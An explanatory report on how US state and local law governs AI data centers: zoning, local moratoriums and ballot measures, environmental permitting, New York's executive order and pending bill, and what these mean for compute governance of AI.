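# State laws on AI data centers in the United States and what their differences mean for governing AI compute

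## What is an AI data center, and which governments have power over it?

A data center is a building full of computers that store, process and send data for people elsewhere. The computers in an AI data center carry chips specialized for AI, and companies use them to train AI models or to run finished ones for customers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, counts a whole campus as one AI data center if its buildings are close together (within about 10 kilometers, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or an operator. The largest can draw more electricity than a big city uses. San Diego averages about 800 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The computers at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, can draw 1,246 MW.

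No single US statute governs an AI data center from land purchase to closure. Federal law covers parts of the process, and most of the remaining rules come from states and thousands of cities and counties, so they vary from state to state. These differences matter to neighbors and electricity customers, and to anyone who hopes to regulate AI through the hardware it runs on, because that hardware has to be located in some state.

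### Chips, megawatts and the companies involved

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), each capable of trillions of calculations per second. Operators pack them tightly into racks the size of refrigerators, and the racks get very hot. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes the usual way to cool them. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates, picks up the heat and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features its analysts use to tell an AI data center from a warehouse in satellite images, which are cooling units with fans, rows of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation.

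A data center's size can be measured in megawatts of IT power or of total facility power. IT power is what the computing equipment needs. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses, and Epoch AI puts it at 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power at peak. For example, if a data center's chips draw 1 MW, its IT power is about 1.74 MW once the processors, memory and networking around them are included, and the whole facility needs between 2.1 and 2.4 MW. The difference matters because state lawmakers mostly use megawatts to define which data centers a law covers. A campus with 80 MW of IT power may need 96 MW or 112 MW in total, so whether it meets a 100 MW threshold can depend on which measure the law uses and how much overhead the campus has.

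The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is measured in total arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier run at about 10^26 FLOP. Inference is running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. A single reply takes around 10^14 FLOP, a trillionth as much as that training run. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.475 million Nvidia H100s, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, and each H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at best. If the whole campus worked on one training run at a third of that speed, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in a little over a day. It could then return to inference, and the building would look the same from outside.

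One company rarely builds, owns and runs every part of an AI data center. A landowner sells or leases the site. A developer constructs the buildings with money from lenders, who often lend to a special-purpose company, a separate legal entity that exists to own one project and borrow against it. An operator runs the data center. A tenant may lease the space and install its own chips, which an AI developer may then rent. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes a campus in Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe builds the facilities, Oracle owns the hardware and OpenAI uses it. Hyperscalers, the companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that run very large data centers, can fill several of these roles themselves.

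AI data centers involve many parties because they cost so much to build and equip. Epoch AI's cost model estimates $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. Its analysts say they sometimes cannot find out who uses a site because the rental deals between AI companies and hyperscalers are often secret. A county board may well know who is building a data center but not whose models will run there.

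### Why regulators look at hardware

Compute governance means regulating AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting the computing hardware it needs. The idea is older, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gave it the form that most later work starts from. The paper, written by researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, sets out three aims. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is computing what, for instance by making cloud companies report large training runs. The second is allocation, which means influencing who gets computing power, for instance by favoring defensive or public-interest uses. The third is enforcement, which means making sure limits are followed. The enforcement proposals are more unusual, and include physical caps on the networking between chips and hardware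 that will not start a risky training run until several parties consent.

Regulators are drawn to hardware because it is easier to control than data, code or trained models, which anyone can copy for almost nothing. A chip has a fixed capacity, and whoever holds it can cut off a user's access. Inspectors can count chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them in one place with a conspicuous power supply. Very few companies make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. American states can't take advantage of this concentration because they have no authority over foreign factories, so their power begins at the data centers where the chips are installed.

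Sastry and colleagues disagreed about which mechanisms for governing compute, if any, would be desirable. They warned that such mechanisms could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and give too few people too much power. They recommended excluding small-scale computing.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how ready they are and finds a shortage of tools for governing compute. Cloud billing records and facility power meters are available now, but they are coarse. Power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such detection raises a false alarm. Chips that securely meter their own operations would need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to come into wide use. Meanwhile, regulators have relied on figures that developers report about themselves,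 both under the European Union's AI Act, which presumes "systemic risk" in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required reports above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out a second weakness, which is that these thresholds apply to training but not to inference, even though a developer can get more from a smaller model by letting it compute longer on each question. In his illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations by one route might take 10^24 by another. He would keep the thresholds as a first screen and add other controls.

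Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should keep the option of restraining AI development, and worries that they may run out of time to do so. Most AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centers, which makes them easy to find. But a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few, and algorithmic progress is estimated to cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take a tenth as many in about two years on the slow estimate, or in about seven months on the fast one. Large data centers currently give regulators their best means of controlling AI development, and in the United States most of the law on large buildings is state and local.

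### Federal, state and local power

The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. Congress's powers to regulate interstate commerce, to tax and to spend could apply to data centers, according to Legis1's summary of a September 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service (the research arm of Congress). The commerce power looks broad enough to cover rules on siting, construction and operation, because lower courts have widely treated the internet as part of interstate commerce, but no court has ruled on data centers specifically. Congress has mostly not regulated data centers so far. *Navigating State Legislation for Building and Operating Data Centers*, a guide from the law firm Foley & Lardner, finds no uniform federal regime for building or running them.

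States can make laws without relying on a power listed in the U.S. Constitution. They have a general authority, called the police power, to make rules for the health, safety and welfare of the people within their borders. Zoning, building codes and the regulation of electric utilities all rest on this power. The private law behind a project, including a data center's leases, building contracts and mortgages, also begins with state law. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* places contract, property, corporate, licensing and tort law in the states' "exclusive domain", which slightly overstates their control because federal law also affects several of those fields, for example through bankruptcy.

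Cities and counties have only the powers their state gives them, because the federal Constitution gives them no independent status. Under Dillon's rule, a local government has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that the grant necessarily implies, and those it cannot do without. If it is doubtful whether a local government has a power, courts rule that it does not. Under home rule, the state constitution or a statute gives a local government broad authority over its own affairs, and it may act unless state law forbids it. Many states combine the two. Texas, for example, lets its larger cities adopt home-rule charters but limits its counties to specifically granted powers.

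Under Dillon's rule, a county can impose a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, on data center approvals only if a state statute permits it, while under home rule it can do so unless a state statute prohibits it. In both cases the legislature can usually override the county, although some state constitutions protect a core of local matters. When a higher level of government displaces the law of a lower one, it is called preemption. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that a West Virginia statute bars counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way". Localities that keep their power do use it, and the same article reports that local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of data center development in 2025.

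Developers deal with these governments one after another, and each stage has its own terms. A by-right use is a land use that needs no discretionary vote if it meets written standards. A vested right lets a developer finish a project under the rules in force when it was approved. Interconnection is the process of studying and approving a large customer's or power plant's connection to the grid. A large-load tariff sets special electricity prices and contract terms for customers above a set demand. Curtailment is an order or agreement to cut a customer's electricity use, usually in a grid emergency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while states regulate retail service.

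| Stage | Body of law | Who decides | What differs by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Zoning and property law | City or county boards, within powers the state grants | Whether a data center is a by-right use or needs a vote; when a developer gains a vested right; whether the state overrides local limits |
| Permits | Building codes; air and water law, with federal minimums under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts | State environmental agencies and local building departments, with federal oversight | How far state standards exceed the federal minimum; how fast agencies must act; whether permit files are online |
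| Power | Utility law | State utility commissions for retail service; FERC for wholesale power and interstate transmission | Where special terms begin (above 100 MW in Georgia) and what customers must pay for unused power (Ohio's minimum is 85% of the subscribed amount), as Foley & Lardner report |
| Tax | State tax codes and local property tax | Legislatures, state agencies, local governments | Whether equipment is exempt, and what investment or jobs the state asks for; 38 states offer some incentive, by The Regulatory Review's count |
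| Construction | Contract, lien and licensing law | The parties first, then courts or arbitrators | Contractors' licenses; payment rules; the claims an unpaid builder has on the property |
| Finance | Corporate, mortgage and secured-lending law | Lenders and borrowers, then courts | Rules for the special-purpose company; how a lender records its claim and forecloses |
| Operation | Reporting, efficiency, water and noise rules | State agencies, utilities, local governments | Which operators must report energy or water use, to whom, and whether the public sees it |
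| Closure | Contract and land-use law, with some new decommissioning rules | Legislatures, local boards, utilities | Whether the owner must set money aside to restore the site |

### Where the computing is, and which way the states are turning

Some states' rules matter far more than others' because those states have more or larger AI data centers. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database listed 99 AI data centers worldwide, including 15 in Texas, 7 each in Ohio and Virginia, and 4 each in Nebraska and Iowa. Site counts are only a rough guide, though, and the largest data centers are more spread out. Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest, followed by New Carlisle in Indiana (1,037 MW of IT power, owned by Amazon and used by Anthropic), Stargate Abilene in Texas (824 MW), Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta in Georgia (636 MW). These five campuses, each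 in a different state and none in Virginia, account for 28% of the IT power in the database.

Computing capacity per megawatt also varies between data centers. Stargate Abilene ranks third by electrical power but second by computing capacity, with the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100 chips, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. Colossus 2 has 50% more computing capacity per megawatt than New Carlisle.

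Hyperscale data centers as a whole, including those used for ordinary cloud computing, are distributed differently from AI data centers. TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets* ranks Northern Virginia first among American markets in early 2026, followed by Oregon, Iowa, Ohio and the Dallas-Fort Worth area. Virginia's long experience with data centers therefore covers a broader industry than AI.

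The AI ranking will also change. Epoch AI's projections from early November 2026 put Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin first by 2028, at 2,263 MW, with sites in New Mexico and Louisiana also in the top five. All of these figures are estimates. Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It thinks its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%), so its list of large sites is more reliable than any state's share calculated from it would be.

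As the campuses have grown, a smaller share of state data center bills has offered incentives. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that about 98 of the 308 bills he reviewed in the summer of 2025 (32%) would have created or increased incentives for data centers, compared with about 54 of 473 (11%) in the 2026 legislatures. Some of those 54 rewarded developers for reducing harm, for example by capturing waste heat. Almost 90% of the 2026 bills were meant to address or investigate the problems that data centers bring.

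Bernard tracks this legislation for an environmental justice group. His newer set seems to include 43 bills from Congress, but these cannot account for the drop, because even if none of them offered an incentive, the share of the remaining 430 that did would be under 13%.

Few bills become law. By the end of July 2026, legislatures had enacted 47 measures from the newer set. Of these, 16 imposed new regulations on data centers, nine reduced existing incentives, 12 called for data collection or a study, and two increased incentives. Bernard also noticed that dislike of AI itself motivates some of the activists who fight local projects but rarely appears in state bills, which treat data centers as physical installations regardless of what their computers do. In Congress, by contrast, at least 13 of the 43 bills mention AI in their titles.

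## Who decides whether a data center may be built on a given piece of land?

In most places, a city or county decides through zoning. Data centers typically need no federal permit (Hunter 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*), so the decision falls to whichever local government has power over the land. In parts of Texas, hardly any government has that power. Similar land could be open to a data center in one state, open only after public hearings in another, and closed in a third.

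### The route from plan to permit

Suppose a developer wants to build a data center on 200 acres of farmland beside a highway. The developer's lawyers will probably start with the comprehensive plan, which sets out how the local government wants land to be developed over the long term. A plan that marks the area for future industry helps the developer, but it doesn't normally give permission to build. Permission comes from the zoning ordinance, which divides the territory into districts and lists the uses allowed in each.

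Sometimes the list includes data centers as a by-right use. Officials then check the project against written standards, such as height limits and distances from property lines, and must approve it if it complies. Other ordinances make data centers a special exception (also called a "special use" or "conditional use"), so the developer needs a permit from the governing body or a zoning board, which holds a public hearing and can refuse the permit or attach conditions. Farmland zoning probably won't allow data centers either way, so this developer would have to ask for a rezoning, which means persuading elected officials to change the law for those 200 acres.

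A rezoning request usually goes first to a planning commission, which holds a hearing and makes a recommendation. The elected council or board then holds its own hearing and votes. Next, reviewers examine the site plan, a detailed drawing of the buildings, roads, drainage and equipment, mostly to check that it follows the rules. Whether the site should have a data center is supposed to be settled by then.

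Voters sometimes have the final say. In Ohio, residents can petition for a referendum on a rezoning. After Wilmington rezoned four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center, opponents filed 1,529 signatures, more than the 1,122 required, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Voters rejected all four rezonings that November. But in Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data center's tax incentives.

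Trenton, another Ohio city, amended its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) describes the dispute that followed over a project by the developer Prologis. Prologis says the city approved plans from September 2025 and issued a certificate in December confirming that zoning allowed the project. A neighbor appealed the site plan approval in April 2026 and lost in June. In November, about 80% of voters backed a charter amendment that bars data centers above 25 MW, a tenth of the 250 MW that Prologis plans. Prologis, which says it has invested more than $42 million, has sued.

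### One parcel in Virginia, Texas and New Jersey

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Virginia follows Dillon's rule, so the county can zone only because a state statute allows it. Compute Law Blog's *Virginia siting rules and local moratoriums for AI data centers* describes how Loudoun has used that power. On March 18, 2025, the county ended by-right data center development countywide. Every new project now needs a special exception, with hearings before the planning commission and the elected Board of Supervisors. Applications already under review on February 12, 2025 could proceed under the old rules, but only if the parcel was more than 500 feet from a residential area and the plans did not change substantially.

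Loudoun County said in March 2024 that it had no legal authority to impose a moratorium on applications, because state law requires it to decide each rezoning or special exception request on its merits. Ending by-right approval is its closest alternative, and other Virginia counties have done the same. Henrico County did so in June 2025, affecting roughly 20,000 acres, and made no exception for proposals still awaiting approval. One developer there, Centra Logistics, had already spent more than $700,000 on a planned campus. No Virginia appellate court has decided whether such spending gives a data center developer a vested right before the county issues a formal permit.

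On unincorporated land in rural Texas, most of these steps don't apply because the legislature has given few counties any power to zone. Without zoning districts, a county has no list of allowed uses, and its commissioners have no land-use permit to refuse. Some counties have tried to stop or slow projects anyway, but *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026) reports that developers' legal challenges are making this difficult. Texas cities do have zoning power, so a data center could need a rezoning on a parcel just inside a city's limits but not on the neighboring parcel outside them.

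Every part of New Jersey lies within a municipality, and the state's Municipal Land Use Law gives each municipality control over zoning. By August 2026, more than 25 municipalities had banned data centers and at least a dozen more had proposed bans, according to *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026). The same law forbids municipalities to pause applications while they rewrite their rules, unless a health professional certifies an imminent danger, in which case the pause can last up to six months. That may be one reason so many have banned data centers without pausing applications first.

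A New Jersey developer can't rely on a township's early support either. Officials in Andover Township moved to rezone an industrial site for a data center, but residents berated them at public meetings, and within months the township banned data centers. "All the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness," Mayor Tom Walsh told Hayes. The developer has sued, arguing that the reversal was arbitrary. Matthew Hale, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, thinks the bans are legally sound, but as of August the courts had not ruled.

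### What a local moratorium does

A moratorium stops the approval process near its beginning. The one in Edmond, Oklahoma, bars the city from accepting rezoning or building-permit applications for new or expanded data centers. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the city council voted 5-0 on November 9 to extend it until June 30, 2027. Some moratoriums apply only to data centers above a certain size, which officials can set very low. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) describes a proposed 180-day pause in Hollis, Maine, that originally covered data centers of 25,000 square feet or more. The town's Select Board cut the threshold to 2,500 square feet before sending the measure to a vote on December 8.

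Most local moratoriums are meant to give officials time to write standards, as *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) explains. Officials can draw on existing guidance, such as the recommendations that Cuyahoga County, Ohio, published for its towns, cited in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026). These include tips for recognizing a data center when the application describes it vaguely, for example as a "light industrial" project.

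The most common length among 126 moratoriums is one year, according to figures Hunter reports from the Digital Infrastructure Governance & Society (DIGS) lab, which is affiliated with the University of Virginia. Local governments have extended at least 25 moratoriums. Several in California began as 45-day emergency measures and were later extended by months or years.

Most of these pauses are too recent to show how they usually end. The lab reviewed 196 that local governments passed between June and August 2026, more than in the first five months of the year combined. Many will expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, and each local government can then adopt permanent rules, ban data centers, extend the pause or let it lapse.

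### Why the counts differ

Several organizations count local restrictions on data centers, but they count different things. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) cites a figure from the news site The Information. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites one from Heatmap, which covers climate and energy. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) uses a dataset kept by FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit that maps energy and data center development. CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) gives a tally for California only.

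| Tracker | Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGS lab | Early November 2026 | More than 300, in 45 states | Local moratoriums in force at the time |
| The Information | June 2026 | More than 300 | Temporary and permanent bans and moratoriums since 2023 |
| Heatmap | August 2026 | More than 530 | Enacted local laws that ban or restrict data centers |
| FracTracker Alliance | August 2026 | Nearly 700, of which 84% enacted | Bans, moratoriums, zoning updates and other restrictions |
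| CalMatters | October 2026 | At least 26 in California since June | Resolutions, moratoriums and bans, passed or proposed |

FracTracker's figure works out to about 590 enacted measures, nearly twice the DIGS count. Zoning updates and permanent bans probably explain much of the gap. Press coverage tends not to distinguish bans from other restrictions. Tilton calls all of the nearly 700 measures "bans", and the headline of Stan (2026), *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in*, uses the same word for places that "block or restrict" data centers. The DIGS figure is the best guide to how many local governments have paused approvals, but it leaves out permanent bans.

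These counts don't measure how much construction the restrictions prevent. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* summarizes a project-by-project review by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Of about 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoriums, only 2.3 gigawatts (11%) looked likely to be delayed, all in three projects. That estimate excludes a state-level pause in Texas.

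The moratoriums often did not cover a project's site or permit, or did not fit its timeline. Many towns, including Oshkosh, Wisconsin, and Woodburn, Oregon, had no project to stop. Stricter zoning can also come too late. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, tightened its data center zoning in October 2026, but a month later its planning commission approved a project under the old ordinance because the developers had applied before the change.

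MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, thinks protests and zoning denials against particular projects have disrupted the industry more than moratoriums have. This would help explain The Regulatory Review's report that local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of development in 2025, before most of the moratoriums existed.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limiting them in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

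Of the 27 successful measures, five banned data centers completely, and 12 banned only large ones or left narrow exceptions. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, will require hyperscale developers to offer financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, so their results changed no law.

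Ohio had 21 of the 41. Ten of its cities and villages voted on charter amendments backed by Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that opposes hyperscale projects, and all ten passed (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A charter is a local government's constitution. A council can repeal an ordinary zoning restriction at its next meeting, but changing the charter takes another public vote, so these limits can outlast the officials now in office.

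In Ohio, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury all banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Trenton chose the same limit, as did a proposed state constitutional amendment that the attorney general cleared for signature-gathering in March. A 25 MW limit rules out the largest campuses but still allows substantial computing. If the limit applies to total facility power, Epoch AI's overhead figures imply 18 to 21 MW of IT power. At the chip densities of New Carlisle and Colossus 2, that would support the equivalent of roughly 14,000 to 25,000 H100s.

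The towns that voted weren't a random sample, since a vote happens only where somebody wants one. But polls also show opposition to local data centers. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed. MultiState cites other polling in which people don't much mind data centers in general but would mostly oppose one within three miles of home. Local votes are about nearby data centers, which puts developers at a disadvantage.

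### How states widen or narrow local power

States differ on whether local governments may restrict data centers. West Virginia bars local limits, while South Dakota's legislature voted in 2026 to protect local authority. Lawmakers there first considered two bills for a one-year statewide moratorium, which opponents said would improperly limit local authority. The legislature then passed SB 135, which, according to MultiState, prevents the state from curbing local power to restrict or ban data centers. A later legislature could repeal that protection.

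Virginia has debated smaller changes. In December 2024 the legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found no compelling reason for the state to intervene in local approvals. It recommended giving localities express authority to require water estimates and noise studies and to cap sound levels. Express authority matters because Virginia follows Dillon's rule, under which localities have only the powers the state grants them.

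In 2025 Virginia's legislature passed a bill that would have made localities require a site assessment before approving any project of 100 MW or more. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, objecting that it limited local discretion. In a sense it did, since localities could no longer have chosen to approve such a project without an assessment.

States can also impose restrictions of their own above the local ones, as New York and Texas did in 2026.

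### What residents and developers want

Residents who seek moratoriums mostly cite electricity rates, water use and higher costs, according to the DIGS lab. Gallup's respondents also mentioned noise and other pollution. The worry about bills is understandable in New Jersey, where households have paid about 22% more for electricity this year than last, or nearly $400 each. But zoning addresses some of these complaints better than others. A town that bans data centers will avoid the noise of their generators, but its electricity prices may still rise because a data center two counties away may draw on the same grid.

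Many residents also object to how the decisions are made. Developers often say little about a project until late in the process, and a by-right approval involves no hearing where residents could ask about it. In Trenton, the activist Lorie Blankenship accused city officials of not being transparent and argued that the project should have required residents' approval.

Developers counter that communities lose a lot by refusing data centers. Data centers supply nearly half of Loudoun County's property tax revenue, which has helped the county cut its residential tax rate by almost 30% over a decade. After voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Governing that the city had signaled it was "closed for business." Building trades unions often side with developers because a large campus can provide years of work for electricians and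 pipefitters.

The developers' better argument is that a strict rule is easier to plan around than one that changes after they have started, because they spend heavily on land, design and site work long before a data center earns anything. Centra Logistics and Prologis both lost certainty about the rules partway through their projects. Aton notes that hundreds of local rulebooks also add time and expense, even where each one is reasonable.

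Fairfax County, Virginia, has tried to answer both complaints with detailed standards. Its 2024 ordinance kept by-right approval in some areas but requires data center buildings to stand at least 200 feet from residential lots. Ground-level equipment must be 300 feet away unless it is fully screened, and developers must commission noise studies before construction and after opening. A site within a mile of a Metrorail station entrance needs a special exception. Developers can read these rules before they buy land. The rules offer much less to neighbors who don't want a data center at any distance, and those neighbors won nearly every vote in November.

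## How have states paused large data centers, and what do the pauses reach?

Zoning is mostly a local power, but a large data center usually also needs approvals that only the state, or a body the state supervises, can give. In the summer of 2026, the governors of New York and Texas each withheld some of those approvals. The press called both actions moratoriums, but they paused different approvals. New York's governor told a state agency not to decide on certain environmental permits. Texas's governor halted new connections to the electric grid and, seven weeks later, environmental permits. Neither governor made it illegal to build a data center, so a project could go ahead if it already had the paused approvals or didn't need them.

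### Why an environmental permit can stop a project

A data center needs environmental permits mostly because of the equipment around its computers. Diesel backup generators emit nitrogen oxides and soot, and the gas turbines that some sites use to make their own power also emit nitrogen oxides. Clearing a large site exposes soil that rain can wash into streams, some cooling systems discharge water, and some sites contain wetlands.

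Federal law sets minimum standards for much of this pollution, but states do most of the permitting. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan to meet those limits. The plan has to include permits for new sources of pollution, so a company needs a permit before it builds generators or turbines that could emit more than a set amount. Under the Clean Water Act, the EPA has authorized nearly every state to issue permits for discharges into rivers and lakes, including stormwater from construction sites. States also require permits of their own, for example to withdraw large amounts of water. Data centers typically need no permit from a federal agency, partly because a state agency issues the permits that federal law requires. In New York that agency is the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), and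 in Texas it is the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ).

The agency checks that an application is complete, then studies the likely pollution, often invites public comment, and grants the permit (usually with conditions) or refuses it. Lawyers call a permit discretionary if officials must use judgment in this way, and ministerial if they must approve anything that meets fixed criteria. For common activities, the agency may issue a general permit, a single set of conditions that any qualifying developer can sign up to. This is roughly the environmental equivalent of by-right zoning.

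These permits give a governor a convenient way to stop construction, because building without a required permit is illegal, the agency is part of the governor's administration, and one instruction covers the whole state. But the permits exist to control pollution, and not every data center needs one. A developer may be able to avoid one by installing fewer generators or choosing a cooling system that discharges nothing. States also can't always delay a decision indefinitely. In areas that meet federal air standards, the Clean Air Act requires a decision on a major new source within a year of a complete application.

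### New York's executive order

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026, making New York the first state with a statewide pause. The pause applies to building or expanding data centers that consume, or can consume, 50 MW or more. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) must hold all pending and future applications for discretionary permits for these projects, except those it had found complete before July 14.

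The pause can cover permits for air pollution, water, wetlands and stormwater, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Data centers can still get ministerial approvals, such as simple registrations and coverage under DEC's existing general permits. The order also does not affect local approvals.

Projects of the same size can therefore be treated differently. If DEC found the air permit application for a 60 MW data center complete in June, the project can proceed. An identical project whose application still lacked an emissions estimate on July 14 has to wait. If a developer can design the generators and drainage so that the site needs only registrations, general permits and local approvals, the project can proceed regardless of when the developer filed the paperwork.

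The order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Davis Polk notes that research includes quantum computing and biomedical work, and that education includes Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions that shares AI computing. So a university consortium could get a permit for a large AI data center while a commercial developer had to wait. This is a small and probably unintended example of what Sastry and colleagues call allocation.

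Foley & Lardner point out that New York's order sets no fixed deadline for the pause, though Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) put its length at up to one year, and Hochul has also spoken of about a year. The pause lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes a generic environmental impact statement, even if that takes more than a year. This is a study of a whole class of projects instead of a single one. It must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and the public gets a hearing and a chance to comment.

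Hochul also gave state agencies other work. Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, had 60 days to publish guidance for towns negotiating benefits from developers, such as money for child care or local infrastructure. DEC has a year to report on whether its water withdrawal rules need changing for data centers. The Department of Public Service must hold a technical conference on connecting large customers by December 31, 2026, and publish its proposals by February 12, 2027. Meeting or missing these deadlines doesn't change when the pause ends.

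The more than 130 data centers already operating in New York can continue under their existing permits. The order matters more for proposed data centers, which tend to be much bigger. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that requests from large customers to connect to the state's grid grew from six projects totaling about 1,045 MW in 2022 to 48 totaling about 12,000 MW at the end of 2025. Those 48 projects average about 250 MW each, five times Hochul's threshold.

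Some developers may try to stay under the 50 MW threshold. Davis Polk advises clients with early-stage projects to consider whether they can restructure below it or qualify for an exemption. The order counts facilities on adjoining sites together, so splitting a campus between neighboring lots probably won't keep it under the threshold, but building the halves in different towns might.

A data center just under the threshold can still hold a lot of computing power. If 49 MW is the total facility power, Epoch AI's overhead figures imply 35 to 41 MW of IT power, enough for the equivalent of roughly 28,000 to 48,000 H100s at the chip densities of New Carlisle and Colossus 2. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format usually used for training. Running at a third of that peak, that many H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 10 to 18 weeks.

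It is unclear whether the order would survive a lawsuit. Davis Wright Tremaine lists several open questions, including whether a governor can suspend permit processing by executive action and whether the order creates new regulatory requirements without formal rulemaking. Developers who had already spent heavily might also claim vested rights.

### The bill on its way to New York's governor

Hochul issued her order instead of acting on a stricter bill that the legislature had passed on June 4. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would bar DEC for one year from issuing any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" to a data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Because the list includes registrations, the bill would close one of the ministerial routes that the order leaves open. Its research exemption is also narrower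 than the order's, covering only facilities that a public research institution controls and uses for research.

The bill and Hochul's order treat unfinished projects differently. The order exempts developers whose applications were complete by July 14, while the bill exempts those that have started construction by the day it takes effect. A developer that met the July 14 deadline but had not started building when the bill took effect would be exempt only from the order. The bill is somewhat more lenient toward existing data centers because it exempts renewals and modifications of permits they already hold. The order has no such exception for large expansions that need a new discretionary permit.

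DEC would also have to write an impact report within 18 months of the bill becoming law, with at least 120 days of public comment on the draft and hearings in at least five regions. The permit pause would last only 12 months, so it could end six months before the report was due. Hochul avoided this problem by tying her pause to the study, but that leaves developers without an end date.

Much of the bill would remain in effect after the pause ends. At least three months before DEC approved a large data center, the developer would have to hold a public hearing in a host community and disclose the project's expected energy and water use and any public incentives. Data centers of 5 MW or more would have to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 and 90% by 2040. New large data centers would also have to fund benefits for their host communities and use American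 iron and steel.

Supporters of the New York bill were still campaigning for it in December. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, reported on December 2 that it was making its way to the governor's desk. According to Foley & Lardner, an official in Governor Hochul's administration had called the bill complicated and said her order was the fastest way to act while negotiations continued. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*, expected her to veto the bill by the end of the year.

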